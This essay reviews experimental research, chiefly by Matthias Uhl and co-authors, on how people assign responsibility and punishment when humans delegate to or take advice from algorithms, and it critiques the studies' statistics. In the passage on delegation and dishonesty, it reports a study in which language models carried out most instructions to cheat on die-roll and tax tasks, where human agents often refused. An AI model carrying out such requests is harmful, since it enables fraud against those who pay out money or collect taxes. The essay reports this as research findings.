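# Matthias Uhl on how responsibility is divided between humans and algorithms

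## Uhl's question and the ideas behind it

Matthias Uhl is a German economist who uses experiments to study ethical questions. He holds the Chair of Economic and Social Ethics at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart. He previously led a research group on the ethics of digitisation at the Technical University of Munich, which he took over in 2017, according to the university's profile of him. He then held a professorship in Ingolstadt on the societal implications of AI. With various co-authors, mainly Jan Gogoll, Till Feier, Sebastian Krügel and Andreas Ostermaier, he investigates whom people blame, credit and punish when a machine contributes to a decision.

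Suppose a doctor follows an AI system's reading of a scan, and the reading is wrong. Philosophers have mostly asked who is responsible for the harm. Uhl's experiments start from that debate, but he wants to know whom patients and bystanders will actually hold responsible, and what doctors will do once they notice how people assign responsibility.

### How a responsibility gap arises

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the agent had enough control over what happened. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not meet it. The epistemic condition requires that the agent could know and understand enough about what they were doing, which rules out a waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned dish.

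Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher (not to be confused with Matthias Uhl), applied these conditions to learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The philosopher John Danaher, quoted in The Irish Times (2023), describes it as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", though a large literature has followed it.

Uhl begins with ordinary devices. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, which gives the operator control, because the operator can predict its behavior and act accordingly. Someone who burns down the house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the damage, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, somebody could have foreseen and prevented the damage.

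This no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to pick its route. It drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the choice of route rested on data the vehicle collected after landing. In another of his cases, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run, but cannot predict what the elevator will do on a given morning.

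Two technical facts support the argument. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, with no list of facts that anyone could read and correct. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, so errors are no longer a sign that somebody built it badly.

We can justly hold people responsible only for what they could control, and control requires some ability to predict. Matthias argues that nobody can sufficiently predict or control a growing class of machine actions. When such an action causes harm, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that we cannot fairly hold any human responsible for the harm. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

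Matthias dismisses the idea of having a human expert check the machine. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, he argues that if an expert were always available, nobody would need the machine. His later chapter *From coder to creator* adds an epistemic reason, which is that no human can supervise in real time a machine with wider senses, faster processing and perfect memory. The footnote's argument fits his example, a rural clinic without a pathologist, but it fits less well in a hospital where the AI system advises a doctor who is already present.

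He concedes more in another footnote, where he says the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. So the gap covers the particular thing the machine did, but does not settle who is responsible for the decision to build it, sell it or switch it on. Much of the later dispute is about how much responsibility can be based on that earlier decision.

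### Replies to Matthias

Robert Sparrow, who wrote about military robots in 2007, shares Andreas Matthias's worry, and both he and Mark Coeckelbergh want humans to make the final decision. *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), which Uhl co-wrote, gives the reason that we can clearly say who is responsible for the outcome, good or bad, only if a human decides. This is the moral case for keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person can check, change or stop a machine's decision.

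Christian List argues that the humans around a complex AI system, even taken together, may not be fairly answerable for all the harm it causes. He therefore suggests that we consider holding the system itself responsible, as we already do with companies. Anyone who accepts that a company can be a moral agent, in addition to its staff, has no principled reason to deny that an AI system could be one too. The analogy seems weakest for sanctions, because a company can be fined money that matters to its owners, while an AI system has no money of its own.

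Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any special responsibility gap. He points out that we already exempt some people from resentment and blame but still find ways to manage and influence them. He argues that AI systems are likewise exempt from our moral attitudes but can still be "controlled, managed, manipulated, and trained". This account helps us decide how to deal with the machine afterwards, but it is less useful to a victim who wants to know who owes them an answer.

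Ezio Di Nucci holds that whoever delegates a task to a machine remains responsible for what the delegation brings about, because responsibility itself cannot be delegated. His position builds on the decision that Matthias left open in his footnote. It has difficulty with the epistemic condition, because the delegator may have had no way of foreseeing the particular harm.

Danaher, by contrast, thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, where no option satisfies every moral claim, people might reasonably relieve themselves of the burden by letting a machine choose.

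Danaher had earlier described a different problem, the retribution gap. In 2016 he argued that people are innate retributivists, who look for a culprit to punish when they see harm. When a robot has caused the harm, they may find no fitting target. Danaher expects this to lead to scapegoating and perhaps to damage the rule of law. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) offers a possible example. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, local people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the accident. This is suggestive at best, since people can have other reasons for disliking such cars. Steven Kraaijeveld, another philosopher, replies that the wish to punish justifies nothing when no one deserves punishment, and that the task is to keep the wish in check, though even then it helps to know when the wish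 arises.

### From who is responsible to whom people blame

The retribution gap is partly a claim about psychology, and at this point two questions come apart. Who is responsible is a moral question. Whom people hold responsible is a factual one, and its subject is perceived responsibility: how much responsibility people assign to someone or something, justified or not. The answers can diverge. The public may excuse a careless company or turn on an operator who could have done nothing. (The terminology can mislead here, because Krügel and colleagues also use "responsibility gap" for a measured drop in the responsibility that people assign to humans.)

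Tigard, for instance, assumes that our usual moral attitudes do not extend to AI systems. Researchers can test whether ordinary people actually withhold those attitudes from AI systems.

Uhl's reason for thinking that the answer matters to ethics runs through incentives. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People assign some of the blame for a bad outcome to the machine.
2. They therefore blame the humans involved less.
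3. Those humans come to expect the lighter blame.
4. So they delegate more, or take less care, than they otherwise would.

If all four steps hold, a mistaken belief about machines leads to real harm, such as doctors tolerating more wrong diagnoses. But each step needs its own evidence. The total amount of blame isn't fixed, so someone could blame the machine without blaming the doctor any less. Steps one and two concern onlookers, while three and four concern the decision-makers.

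The evidence is uneven. On the second step, Feier and colleagues found that people punished failed delegation less when the delegate was a machine. Yet *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that selfish decision-makers received the same punishment whether an AI or a human had advised them, and that observers thought those who followed the AI were *more* responsible. Both results can be right because advice differs from delegation, but the step clearly does not hold everywhere. The third step looks weaker still, since the delegators whom Feier and colleagues studied did not exploit the leniency. The fourth step has outside support. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that people cheat more when they delegate to machines, and that over 80 percent cheated when they could just set the machine a goal. But cheaters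 may be easing their own conscience without thinking about what others will say, in which case step four is true for a reason that has little to do with step three.

### Order ethics

The argument's quick move from moral attitudes to incentives reflects order ethics, an approach well established in European business ethics. Order ethics looks first to the rules and institutions under which people act, and only then to their individual virtue. Its adherents would rather change the rules so that people benefit from behaving decently than ask them to do so to their own disadvantage. In *Business Ethics*, Lütge and Uhl (2021) present it as an alternative to a virtue ethics that globalisation has put under strain, and treat the justification of a norm and its implementation as separate topics. A justified norm can still fail if people lose too much by following it.

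In *Leviathan for Sale*, Gogoll and Uhl (2020) tested whether people see the value of such rules. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state. The hypothesis, which comes from David Hume, is that people rely on personal trust even among strangers, where it serves them badly. They put 304 students into anonymous groups of two or six and showed them a counter that rose from €0 to €15 over five minutes. Anyone could press a button marked "snap", and the first to do so took the amount on the counter and left the others with nothing. If nobody pressed, everyone got €15.

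Before playing, each student stated how much they would pay to have the button disabled. The computer compared the group's lowest offer with a random price, and the group bought the protection at that price if the offer was high enough. Nobody could therefore gain by misstating what the protection was worth to them.

About 60 percent of the students held out to the end, in small and large groups alike, but the average player without protection still lost €7.42 of the possible €15 in groups of two and €13.54 in groups of six. The average offer for protection rose only from €4.43 to €5.66. Offers were low partly because players trusted others too much, but many also misjudged themselves. Someone who will snap at €8 can get at most €8 without the protection, and should therefore pay at least €7 for it. Nearly half of those who snapped in the small groups, and almost two thirds in the large ones,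 had offered less than the minimum for the point at which they snapped.

Gogoll and Uhl conclude that people underrate institutions, especially new ones. However, the students played only once. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, players who at first disliked sanctions all eventually chose to live under them. Gogoll and Uhl answer that people seldom get such clear feedback outside the laboratory. Their experiment also idealized the institution, which worked every time and which nobody could abuse.

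If the public is lenient toward people who delegate to machines, appeals to those people's conscience will not compensate for that leniency. Feier and colleagues therefore call for rules that make companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for the harm their artificial agents cause. Uhl also wrote a chapter titled *Order Ethics: A Contemporary Ethics for the Digital Society*, which bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, lists under 2022.

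### Can lay opinion matter to ethics?

A moral philosopher may object that even if most Germans thought a diagnostic program deserved part of the blame for a missed tumour, their opinion would not make the program a moral agent. Some ethicists give no weight to intuitions about particular cases, according to a chapter abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The chapter appears in *Experimental Ethics*, a 2014 volume that Uhl co-edited.

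Uhl and his co-authors largely grant the point. Feier and colleagues write that their findings alone need have no moral significance, because people can punish without any ethical justification. They defend a more modest role for experiments. Gogoll and Uhl leave ultimate goals to philosophy and assign to economics the question of which behaviour best promotes a given goal. Feier and colleagues add that moral philosophers have always needed facts of that kind, and they cite Kant's principle that "ought implies can". On this account, lay opinion does not determine which goals to pursue, but any plan for reaching them has to take it into account.

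I think that is the right reply for them to make, though it has a price.

The relevance of lay opinion now depends on steps three and four. If doctors never noticed the leniency, or noticed it but took the same care, the public's error would matter little. The reply also depends on a separate moral premise, that the extra delegation is bad. In Danaher's tragic choices, it might not be.

Krügel and colleagues have a second reply that does not depend on incentives. Some philosophers propose closing responsibility gaps by having people voluntarily answer for harm that was not strictly their fault. That can work only if the people harmed accept the answer from the person who offers it, and whether they do is again a question about lay opinion.

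### Two ways of finding out

Uhl's group gathers its evidence by two methods. One is the vignette survey, in which people read a short description of a case and judge it. Krügel and colleagues described a patient, Maria, whose doctor follows mistaken advice and misses her tumour. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the advice came from an AI system or from a colleague, and all rated the doctor's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 6. Because of the random assignment, a difference in the ratings suggests that the type of adviser caused it. Such surveys can reach a representative sample of a country and cover events that researchers could not stage, such as a missed cancer. But respondents have nothing at stake when they give a rating, and people who tick "full responsibility" may act differently when they have the power to punish.

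In an incentivised laboratory experiment, as with the snap button, participants respond to one another's actual decisions, and their choices affect how much real money people take home. Feier and colleagues measured blame by letting participants raise or cut another person's pay, partly because they think punishment deters wrongdoers more than blame alone. They also hold that some moral reactions emerge only when people interact with machines, so surveys and philosophical reflection alone would miss them. The drawback is that the setting is artificial. Their participants, who were at a German university and 23 years old on average, solved picture puzzles for small sums, and the researchers say others must repeat the result in different settings before anyone can rule out an artefact of the design.

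## Who is punished when a delegated task goes wrong

When people delegate, they hand a whole task to someone or something else, and a third person may bear the consequences. Before studying punishment, Uhl's group asked whether people are willing to delegate such tasks to a machine.

### Reluctance to delegate to machines

Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm should carry out a task that affected a third party's earnings. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, report that 73.48 percent chose the human and only 26.52 percent the algorithm. They describe the task as a decision in a trust game, where one player hands money to another and hopes to get some of it back, and they add that the algorithm exactly reproduced earlier human play. Feier and colleagues, who include both of the original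 experimenters, describe the task as purely mathematical. (Kirchkamp and Strobel were citing an earlier working paper, which may explain the discrepancy.)

Impartial observers could then reward or punish the participants for their choice. They gave larger rewards for delegating to a human than to a machine, whether the outcome was good or bad.

Gogoll and Uhl tested whether participants thought the machine was less useful for the task or trusted it less. Neither explanation accounted for the pattern, and neither did the others they explored in a survey afterwards. They concluded that people may simply be averse to using machines in moral matters. This is a case of algorithm aversion, the reluctance to let an algorithm decide even when it performs at least as well as a person.

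The term "aversion" covers whatever reluctance other explanations fail to account for, so it leaves the cause open. In *People prefer moral discretion to algorithms*, Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) suggest that people want a decision-maker who can use discretion, which an algorithm that rigidly applies fixed fairness principles cannot do. Uhl also suspects that people dislike handing responsibility to algorithms because this gets in the way of retribution, according to *Responsibility and Retribution, or Why We Mistrust Algorithms*, a summary of one of his talks from the Wittenberg Center for Global Ethics (WCGE). This suggestion uses Danaher's retribution gap to explain algorithm aversion. It raises the question of how people with the power to punish treat the delegator when a machine fails.

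### The puzzle experiment

Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 participants in six sessions in 2019. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed three patterns in a row, and the participant had to pick the fourth from four options, ignoring colours and all shapes except circles. The researchers used pictures because people tend to doubt that a computer could fail at arithmetic. Participants got 4.2 of the ten puzzles wrong on average.

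Participants learned only after the puzzles what kind of agent they could delegate to. For 76 of them it was another participant, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm. Everyone saw a chart of how often the possible agents made mistakes. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room, so participants had no reason to prefer either kind of agent for its ability. They also gave the algorithm no name, voice or face, since people tend to hold a machine more responsible when it seems human.

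Each participant then decided whether their own answers or the agent's should count. The computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and a different participant received a bonus only if it was correct. The delegator's own bonus did not depend on the choice.

In the last relevant stage, participants judged the person whose decision affected them. They could raise or cut that person's pay by up to 40 units (€4). They did not know what the person had chosen or how it had turned out, so they entered four amounts, one for each combination of choice (doing the task or delegating it) and outcome (success or failure). Only the amount that matched the actual events took effect. This procedure, which economists call the strategy method, collects four judgments from each participant, but people may react more calmly to an imagined failure than to one that has just cost them money.

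The average adjustments, in units, were as follows.

| Outcome | Available agent | Own work | Delegated | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| Failure | Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |
| Success | Human | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Success | Machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Delegating to a human made no significant difference to the delegator's pay. Delegating to a machine made a significant difference only after failure, when delegators received more than people who had failed at the task themselves. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

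### Problems with the conclusion

The differences in the table, and the other calculations below, do not appear in the paper, but they follow from its published figures.

All the averages are positive, so even after a failure, participants on average raised the other person's pay. "Less punishment" here therefore means a larger reward. Delegators whose machine failed received an average of €1.30 extra, about 44 cents more than the 85 cents received by people who had failed alone. Some participants must have made cuts, because the amounts vary too widely for everyone to have entered zero or more.

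The contrast between failure and success is also weak. Machine delegators gained 4.43 units after failure and 3.22 after success, a gap of about 12 cents. One of these results is significant and the other is not, but that does not make them significantly different from each other. Delegators to machines also lost slightly more by failing rather than succeeding than delegators to humans did. With a machine, the average adjustment fell from 27.00 after success to 12.96 after failure, a loss of 14.04 units. With a human agent, it fell from 20.94 to 8.26, a loss of 12.68. Perhaps participants approved a little more of delegating to the algorithm, whatever the outcome. That would be a preference about delegation rather than blame shifting, in which one party gets less blame because another carried out the act.

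The most serious problem is that Feier and colleagues report no test of whether the advantage of delegating was larger in the machine group than in the human group, which is the comparison the experiment was meant to make. Each p-value compares own work with delegation *within* one group. After failure, the two advantages differ by 3.46 units (4.43 minus 0.97). Working backwards from the published p-values gives this difference a p-value of roughly 0.20, so chance could easily produce it. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of 5 units within a group, and detecting one of the same size between the groups would have taken about twice as many people. Their data are online, so anyone can run the exact test.

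The leniency may still be real. The estimate points in the direction that Feier and colleagues propose, and a larger sample might confirm it. But they also infer that the leniency is a "subtle behavioral tendency" and not the result of ethical reflection. Their only basis for this is that the leniency appears with machines and not with humans, a difference they did not test.

In the 2021 preprint, Feier and colleagues wrote that decision-makers could "rid themselves of guilt" more easily through machines, and that delegators "successfully shift blame". In the published 2022 version, they used the same data but wrote about avoiding punishment instead. The later wording is better because the experimenters measured changes in pay and did not ask the delegators how guilty they felt.

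The preprint also opens with the case of Lufthansa, whose fares on German routes rose sharply after Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, answered that companies can't hide behind algorithms. Feier and colleagues suggest that companies may in fact be able to. But they also report that the excuse did little to calm the public, so the case supports Mundt at least as well as it supports them. Passengers may have suspected that Lufthansa profited from the higher fares, whereas the delegators in the laboratory gained nothing from a wrong answer.

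### Other studies of how people judge delegators

Motive seems to matter. Bigman and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* that when an algorithm had caused discrimination, people were less outraged and less inclined to find the company legally liable, because they attribute less prejudice to an algorithm. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced gender inequality. The study supports leniency more strongly than the puzzle experiment does, but its explanation based on prejudice does not apply to that experiment, because a wrong answer to a picture puzzle involves no prejudice, whether a person or an algorithm gives it.

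*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a different result from a modified trust game in which lenders could make a lending decision themselves or delegate it to a person or an algorithm. Borrowers were less likely to repay after delegation, especially when the lender had delegated to an algorithm. They explained that the lender had shown little effort or involvement. Lenders were still more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, so they either did not foresee this reaction or did not mind it.

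Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, let one participant reward or penalise another for the performance of an investment. The evaluations depended on the result, whether the other participant had decided personally or delegated to an algorithm. Merz and Terrucha also find that outcomes drive punishment in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, a preliminary report on an online experiment. When the outcome was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between human and AI decisions.

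That fits the largest effect in the puzzle experiment, which Feier and colleagues discuss least. People earned 13 to 15 units more for success than for failure in every condition, about three times the advantage of having delegated to a machine after failure. Whether delegating to a machine raises or lowers punishment seems to depend on what people infer about the delegator. A lender who leaves the decision to an algorithm may look indifferent to the borrower, while someone who leaves a puzzle to an equally good algorithm may look sensible, or at least harmless. No study has yet varied this impression within a single experiment, so the explanation remains a guess.

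### Do people exploit the leniency?

The incentive argument also requires that decision-makers expect lighter treatment and act on it. In the puzzle experiment, 46.1 percent of participants delegated when the agent was human and 56.2 percent when it was a machine, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.28). Participants who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, as were those who were more cautious.

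Feier and colleagues find it reassuring that participants did not exploit the leniency, but the data are compatible with anything from slightly less delegation to machines to about 26 percentage points more. Participants also had little incentive to exploit it, since even one who predicted the judgments perfectly could gain only 30 to 45 cents by delegating to the machine. A manager who might lose a job over a bad decision has far more reason to delegate to a machine to avoid blame.

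People can also use a machine to feel less responsible, whatever others think. Kirchkamp and Strobel studied this with 399 participants in Jena, using a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. The choice was between €10 each and a selfish split of €12 for the decider and €2 for the recipient. Some participants decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second player, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. In another group, a computer chose for the second player, and it chose the selfish split as often as people had before.

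On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 16 points less responsible. The 2.35-point difference between human and computer partners was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), and feelings of guilt did not differ detectably either. Diffusion of responsibility, in which each party feels little responsibility because several share it, therefore seems to occur with machines too. The lower sense of responsibility did not lead to significantly more selfish choices. Participants knew exactly how the computer would behave, which is rarely true of a learning system.

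Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on cheating. In the basic task, people rolled a die in private and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 participants either reported ten rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

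- They wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each roll.
- They chose one of three sets of example reports, honest or dishonest to different degrees, from which the machine would learn.
- They turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95 percent were honest when they reported for themselves. The figure was about 75 percent with explicit rules, 50 percent with examples and 15 percent with the dial. A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

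These effects are much larger than any in the puzzle experiment, but they arise mostly because the dial lets people stay vague and cheat without spelling out a lie. When participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans (p = 0.12). In a similar experiment on tax evasion, they wanted machine agents to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* quotes Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, saying that AI creates "a convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. That describes the dial well but is much less true of written instructions, which are now the main way people instruct AI systems.

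Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the method allowed them to stay vague, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer. This is evidence against deliberate exploitation. People used the vagueness as cover when they had it, but they did not delegate more often to get it.

The larger difference was between human and machine agents. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, which newer ones have since replaced, carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the die-roll task. Delegating to a machine can therefore increase cheating even if the people giving instructions are no more dishonest than before, because the machine is less likely to refuse.

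Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, do find people who try to deflect responsibility. Their participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in the transfer. ChatGPT only gave the recipient a code needed for the payment, and involving it made the experiment considerably longer. About 35 percent still involved it, and they gave significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT, to separate the effect of ChatGPT's perceived responsibility from that of distance alone.

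People chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and generous people, who would otherwise have given more, were more likely to do so. So were people who thought it bore more responsibility for the transfer. Self-selection could bias the comparison if selfish people were the ones who liked using ChatGPT, but here the selection seems to run the other way. This suggests that people who would feel guilty about giving less have the most need of an excuse.

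Hüholt and Szech (2026) report two experiments in *Trusting machines with morality*. The 5,639 participants faced a moral choice between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net that protects one child from malaria and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the choice of one participant in ten. Participants could delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI, but would then never learn which donation was made. In the first experiment, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 6.75 percent to a human. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.32 percent to a human.

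This is the reverse of what Gogoll and Uhl found. Hüholt and Szech explain that people object to machines in moral matters when they are observers or the case is hypothetical, but accept them more when they have to decide themselves. That cannot fully explain the difference, because Gogoll and Uhl's participants also made decisions that affected other people's money. But they had to pick either a human or a machine, whereas Hüholt and Szech's participants could keep the decision, and most did. Someone who wants to hand over a hard choice may feel that leaving it to a stranger neglects their duty, while an AI at least seems like a different way of deciding. People had also become far more familiar with AI between the two studies.

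Hüholt and Szech argue that delegators want to shed responsibility. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.92 to 29.74 percent, while delegation to a human fell from 20.67 to 15.93 percent. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the stakes were real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale), and no such shift occurred among those who could delegate only to a human. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-deception, in which people exaggerate the AI's abilities so that they can delegate with a good conscience. The participants' own explanations fit this interpretation less well. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would decide better, and only 19 percent that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, 44 percent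 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. People who deceive themselves would not report it, but some participants may sincerely have thought the AI was better at comparing charities.

Hüholt and Szech mention the leniency that Feier and colleagues reported as a possible incentive to delegate. But nobody could punish the participants in Hüholt and Szech's experiment or in the die-roll task, so those who delegated could escape only their own sense of responsibility. To find out whether people choose machines because they expect others to punish them less, researchers would have to repeat the puzzle experiment with higher stakes and many more participants, and ask the delegators beforehand how they expect to be treated.

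## How responsibility is divided when a machine advises a doctor

A doctor who takes advice from an AI system still makes the diagnosis rather than delegating it to the machine. Uhl's group wanted to know whether people hold the machine responsible anyway, and whether they then hold the humans involved less responsible. Their main evidence is the survey by Krügel and colleagues about Maria and her doctor.

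### Sixteen versions of one diagnosis

The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a colleague, whether the adviser reported a tumour, whether the advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it. Each respondent read one of the 16 resulting versions.

Of the 2,376 people who took part, the researchers kept the 1,653 who answered two comprehension questions correctly, or about 100 per version. They had registered this rule in advance, but with 30 percent of participants excluded, the sample may no longer represent the German public very well.

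Respondents rated the moral responsibility of six parties from 0 (none) to 6 (full): the doctor, the recommender, the hospital's management, the doctor's instructors, Maria, and either the colleague's instructors or the AI system's developers. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could assign more responsibility to one without assigning less to another.

Krügel and colleagues then added up the responsibility ratings for all the humans. For correct diagnoses, the total was 16.30 with an AI system and 18.18 with a colleague. For wrong diagnoses, it was 13.70 and 15.77. When they included the rating for the AI system, the totals were almost equal, at 18.01 against 18.18 for correct diagnoses and 15.56 against 15.77 for wrong ones. Krügel and colleagues conclude that the AI system takes on responsibility that would otherwise go to humans.

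### Where the missing points go

The human totals cover six people when the recommender is a colleague but only five when it is an AI system. The average human gets slightly more responsibility when the recommender is an AI system, at 3.26 points versus 3.03 for correct diagnoses and 2.74 versus 2.63 for wrong ones.

The average ratings across all versions show who gains and who loses.

| Party | With a colleague | With an AI system | Difference |
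|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5.02 | 5.22 | +0.20 |
| Recommender | 3.49 | 1.78 | −1.71 |
| Hospital management | 2.70 | 3.10 | +0.40 |
| Colleague's instructors or AI developers | 1.86 | 2.63 | +0.77 |

When a machine replaces the colleague, the human total loses the colleague's 3.49 points. The doctor, the management and the developers together gain 1.37 points, so the human total falls by about 2.1. The AI system receives 1.78 points, which makes up most of that drop. The published totals imply that the points given to the other two parties, Maria and the doctor's instructors, hardly change.

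So the gap arises because the machine replaces a colleague who would have shared the blame. Respondents actually held the doctor slightly *more* responsible (p = 0.002). This weakens the incentive argument, which depends on decision-makers expecting less blame.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Krügel and colleagues point out that only humans can care how a diagnosis turns out. A hospital that replaces a second doctor with software loses someone who had a reason to be careful, even if the first doctor stays as careful as before. But many hospitals will give an AI system to a doctor who previously worked alone. The survey has no version in which a doctor works alone, so it can't show whether adding the system raises or lowers the doctor's responsibility.

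### Following wrong advice and overruling right advice

If the doctor followed a colleague's wrong advice, respondents held the colleague (4.66) almost as responsible as the doctor (4.97). They gave an AI system only 2.72 for the same advice. Its developers got 3.56, compared with 1.97 for the colleague's instructors, and the management got 3.19 with an AI system and 2.37 with a colleague. The combined score for the recommender and the people who trained or built it was similar in both cases (6.63 with a colleague and 6.28 with an AI system), so responsibility mainly moves from the recommender to its makers. Respondents seem to treat the bad advice partly as a product defect, like the exploding candle.

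If the doctor wrongly overruled an AI system that was right, the system's rating fell to 0.87 and the developers' to 1.14. This is the only case in which counting the AI system did not close the gap between the totals, which were 13.43 with an AI system and 14.67 with a colleague (p = 0.030). The colleague who had been right still received 2.02 points, and the 1.15 points more than the AI system received account for nearly all of the difference. Perhaps respondents felt that a colleague should have objected more firmly. But this was one of four such comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after correcting for that.

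The doctor's own rating hardly depended on whether the doctor had followed or overruled the advice, but it was already close to the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Legal judgments seem more sensitive. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to find the radiologist culpable if an AI system had detected what the radiologist missed. Telling participants the system's error rate weakened this effect.

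In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that if disagreeing with the AI system can count against radiologists later, they have a reason not to disagree, and patients may face unnecessary follow-up. Doctors would then defer to the machine because they fear heavier blame, which is almost the opposite of Uhl's worry that they would defer because they expect lighter blame.

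### What the AI system's rating means

When the diagnosis was correct, respondents cared little how the doctor had reached it. Doctors who overruled wrong advice got slightly more credit than those who followed right advice (5.37 against 5.09 with an AI system, 5.12 against 4.83 with a colleague). The AI system got 1.99 points when its advice was right and 1.38 when its advice was wrong and the doctor ignored it, though it hardly deserves credit for the diagnosis in the second case. Some respondents may have given every party on the list a point or two, so the average of 1.78 probably overstates how responsible people think the system is. The rise from 0.87 to 2.72 when the doctor followed its wrong advice is better evidence that they blame it at all.

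Respondents who agreed more strongly that machines may one day become conscious assigned more responsibility to the AI system (p < 0.001). The colleague's rating showed no such link (p = 0.851), so these respondents were not simply giving higher ratings in general. But Krügel and colleagues asked about consciousness at the end of the survey, so some people who had just blamed a machine may have agreed in order to make their earlier answer seem consistent. The question was also about what machines might become, so the answers are weak evidence of whether respondents thought this system had a mind.

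"Moral responsibility" can mean several things. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha distinguished eight meanings in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), which reports two experiments on bail decisions with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems about as much as humans for the same task and saw both as equally the cause of what happened. They assigned more responsibility to humans only in the senses that concern present and future duties. If some of the German respondents had duties in mind, that could partly explain why the AI system scored so far below the colleague.

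### Do people blame the human more or less?

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared how people assigned responsibility when a driver's AI assistant was on and when it was off, which the German survey did not do. Their 746 participants read about a driver at a junction with poor visibility and rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the assistant's 137 points higher, so the assistant received far more credit than blame. Participants still described the assistant as a tool.

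In a follow-up with 194 participants, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label and described an ordinary warning system. They conclude that responsibility shifts away from the driver only when AI is involved. The data support only part of this conclusion, because the ordinary system gained no responsibility of its own but the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the system was on. Based on the published confidence intervals, the difference between 28 and 17 points has a p-value of roughly 0.16. Participants may also have thought it careless to drive with an available assistant switched off, which would raise the driver's rating in the comparison group.

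These results are compatible with the German ones. Longin and colleagues compared help from an AI system with no help, while Krügel and colleagues compared it with help from a person. Perhaps any help makes the decision-maker seem less responsible, and help from a person does so slightly more than help from an AI system.

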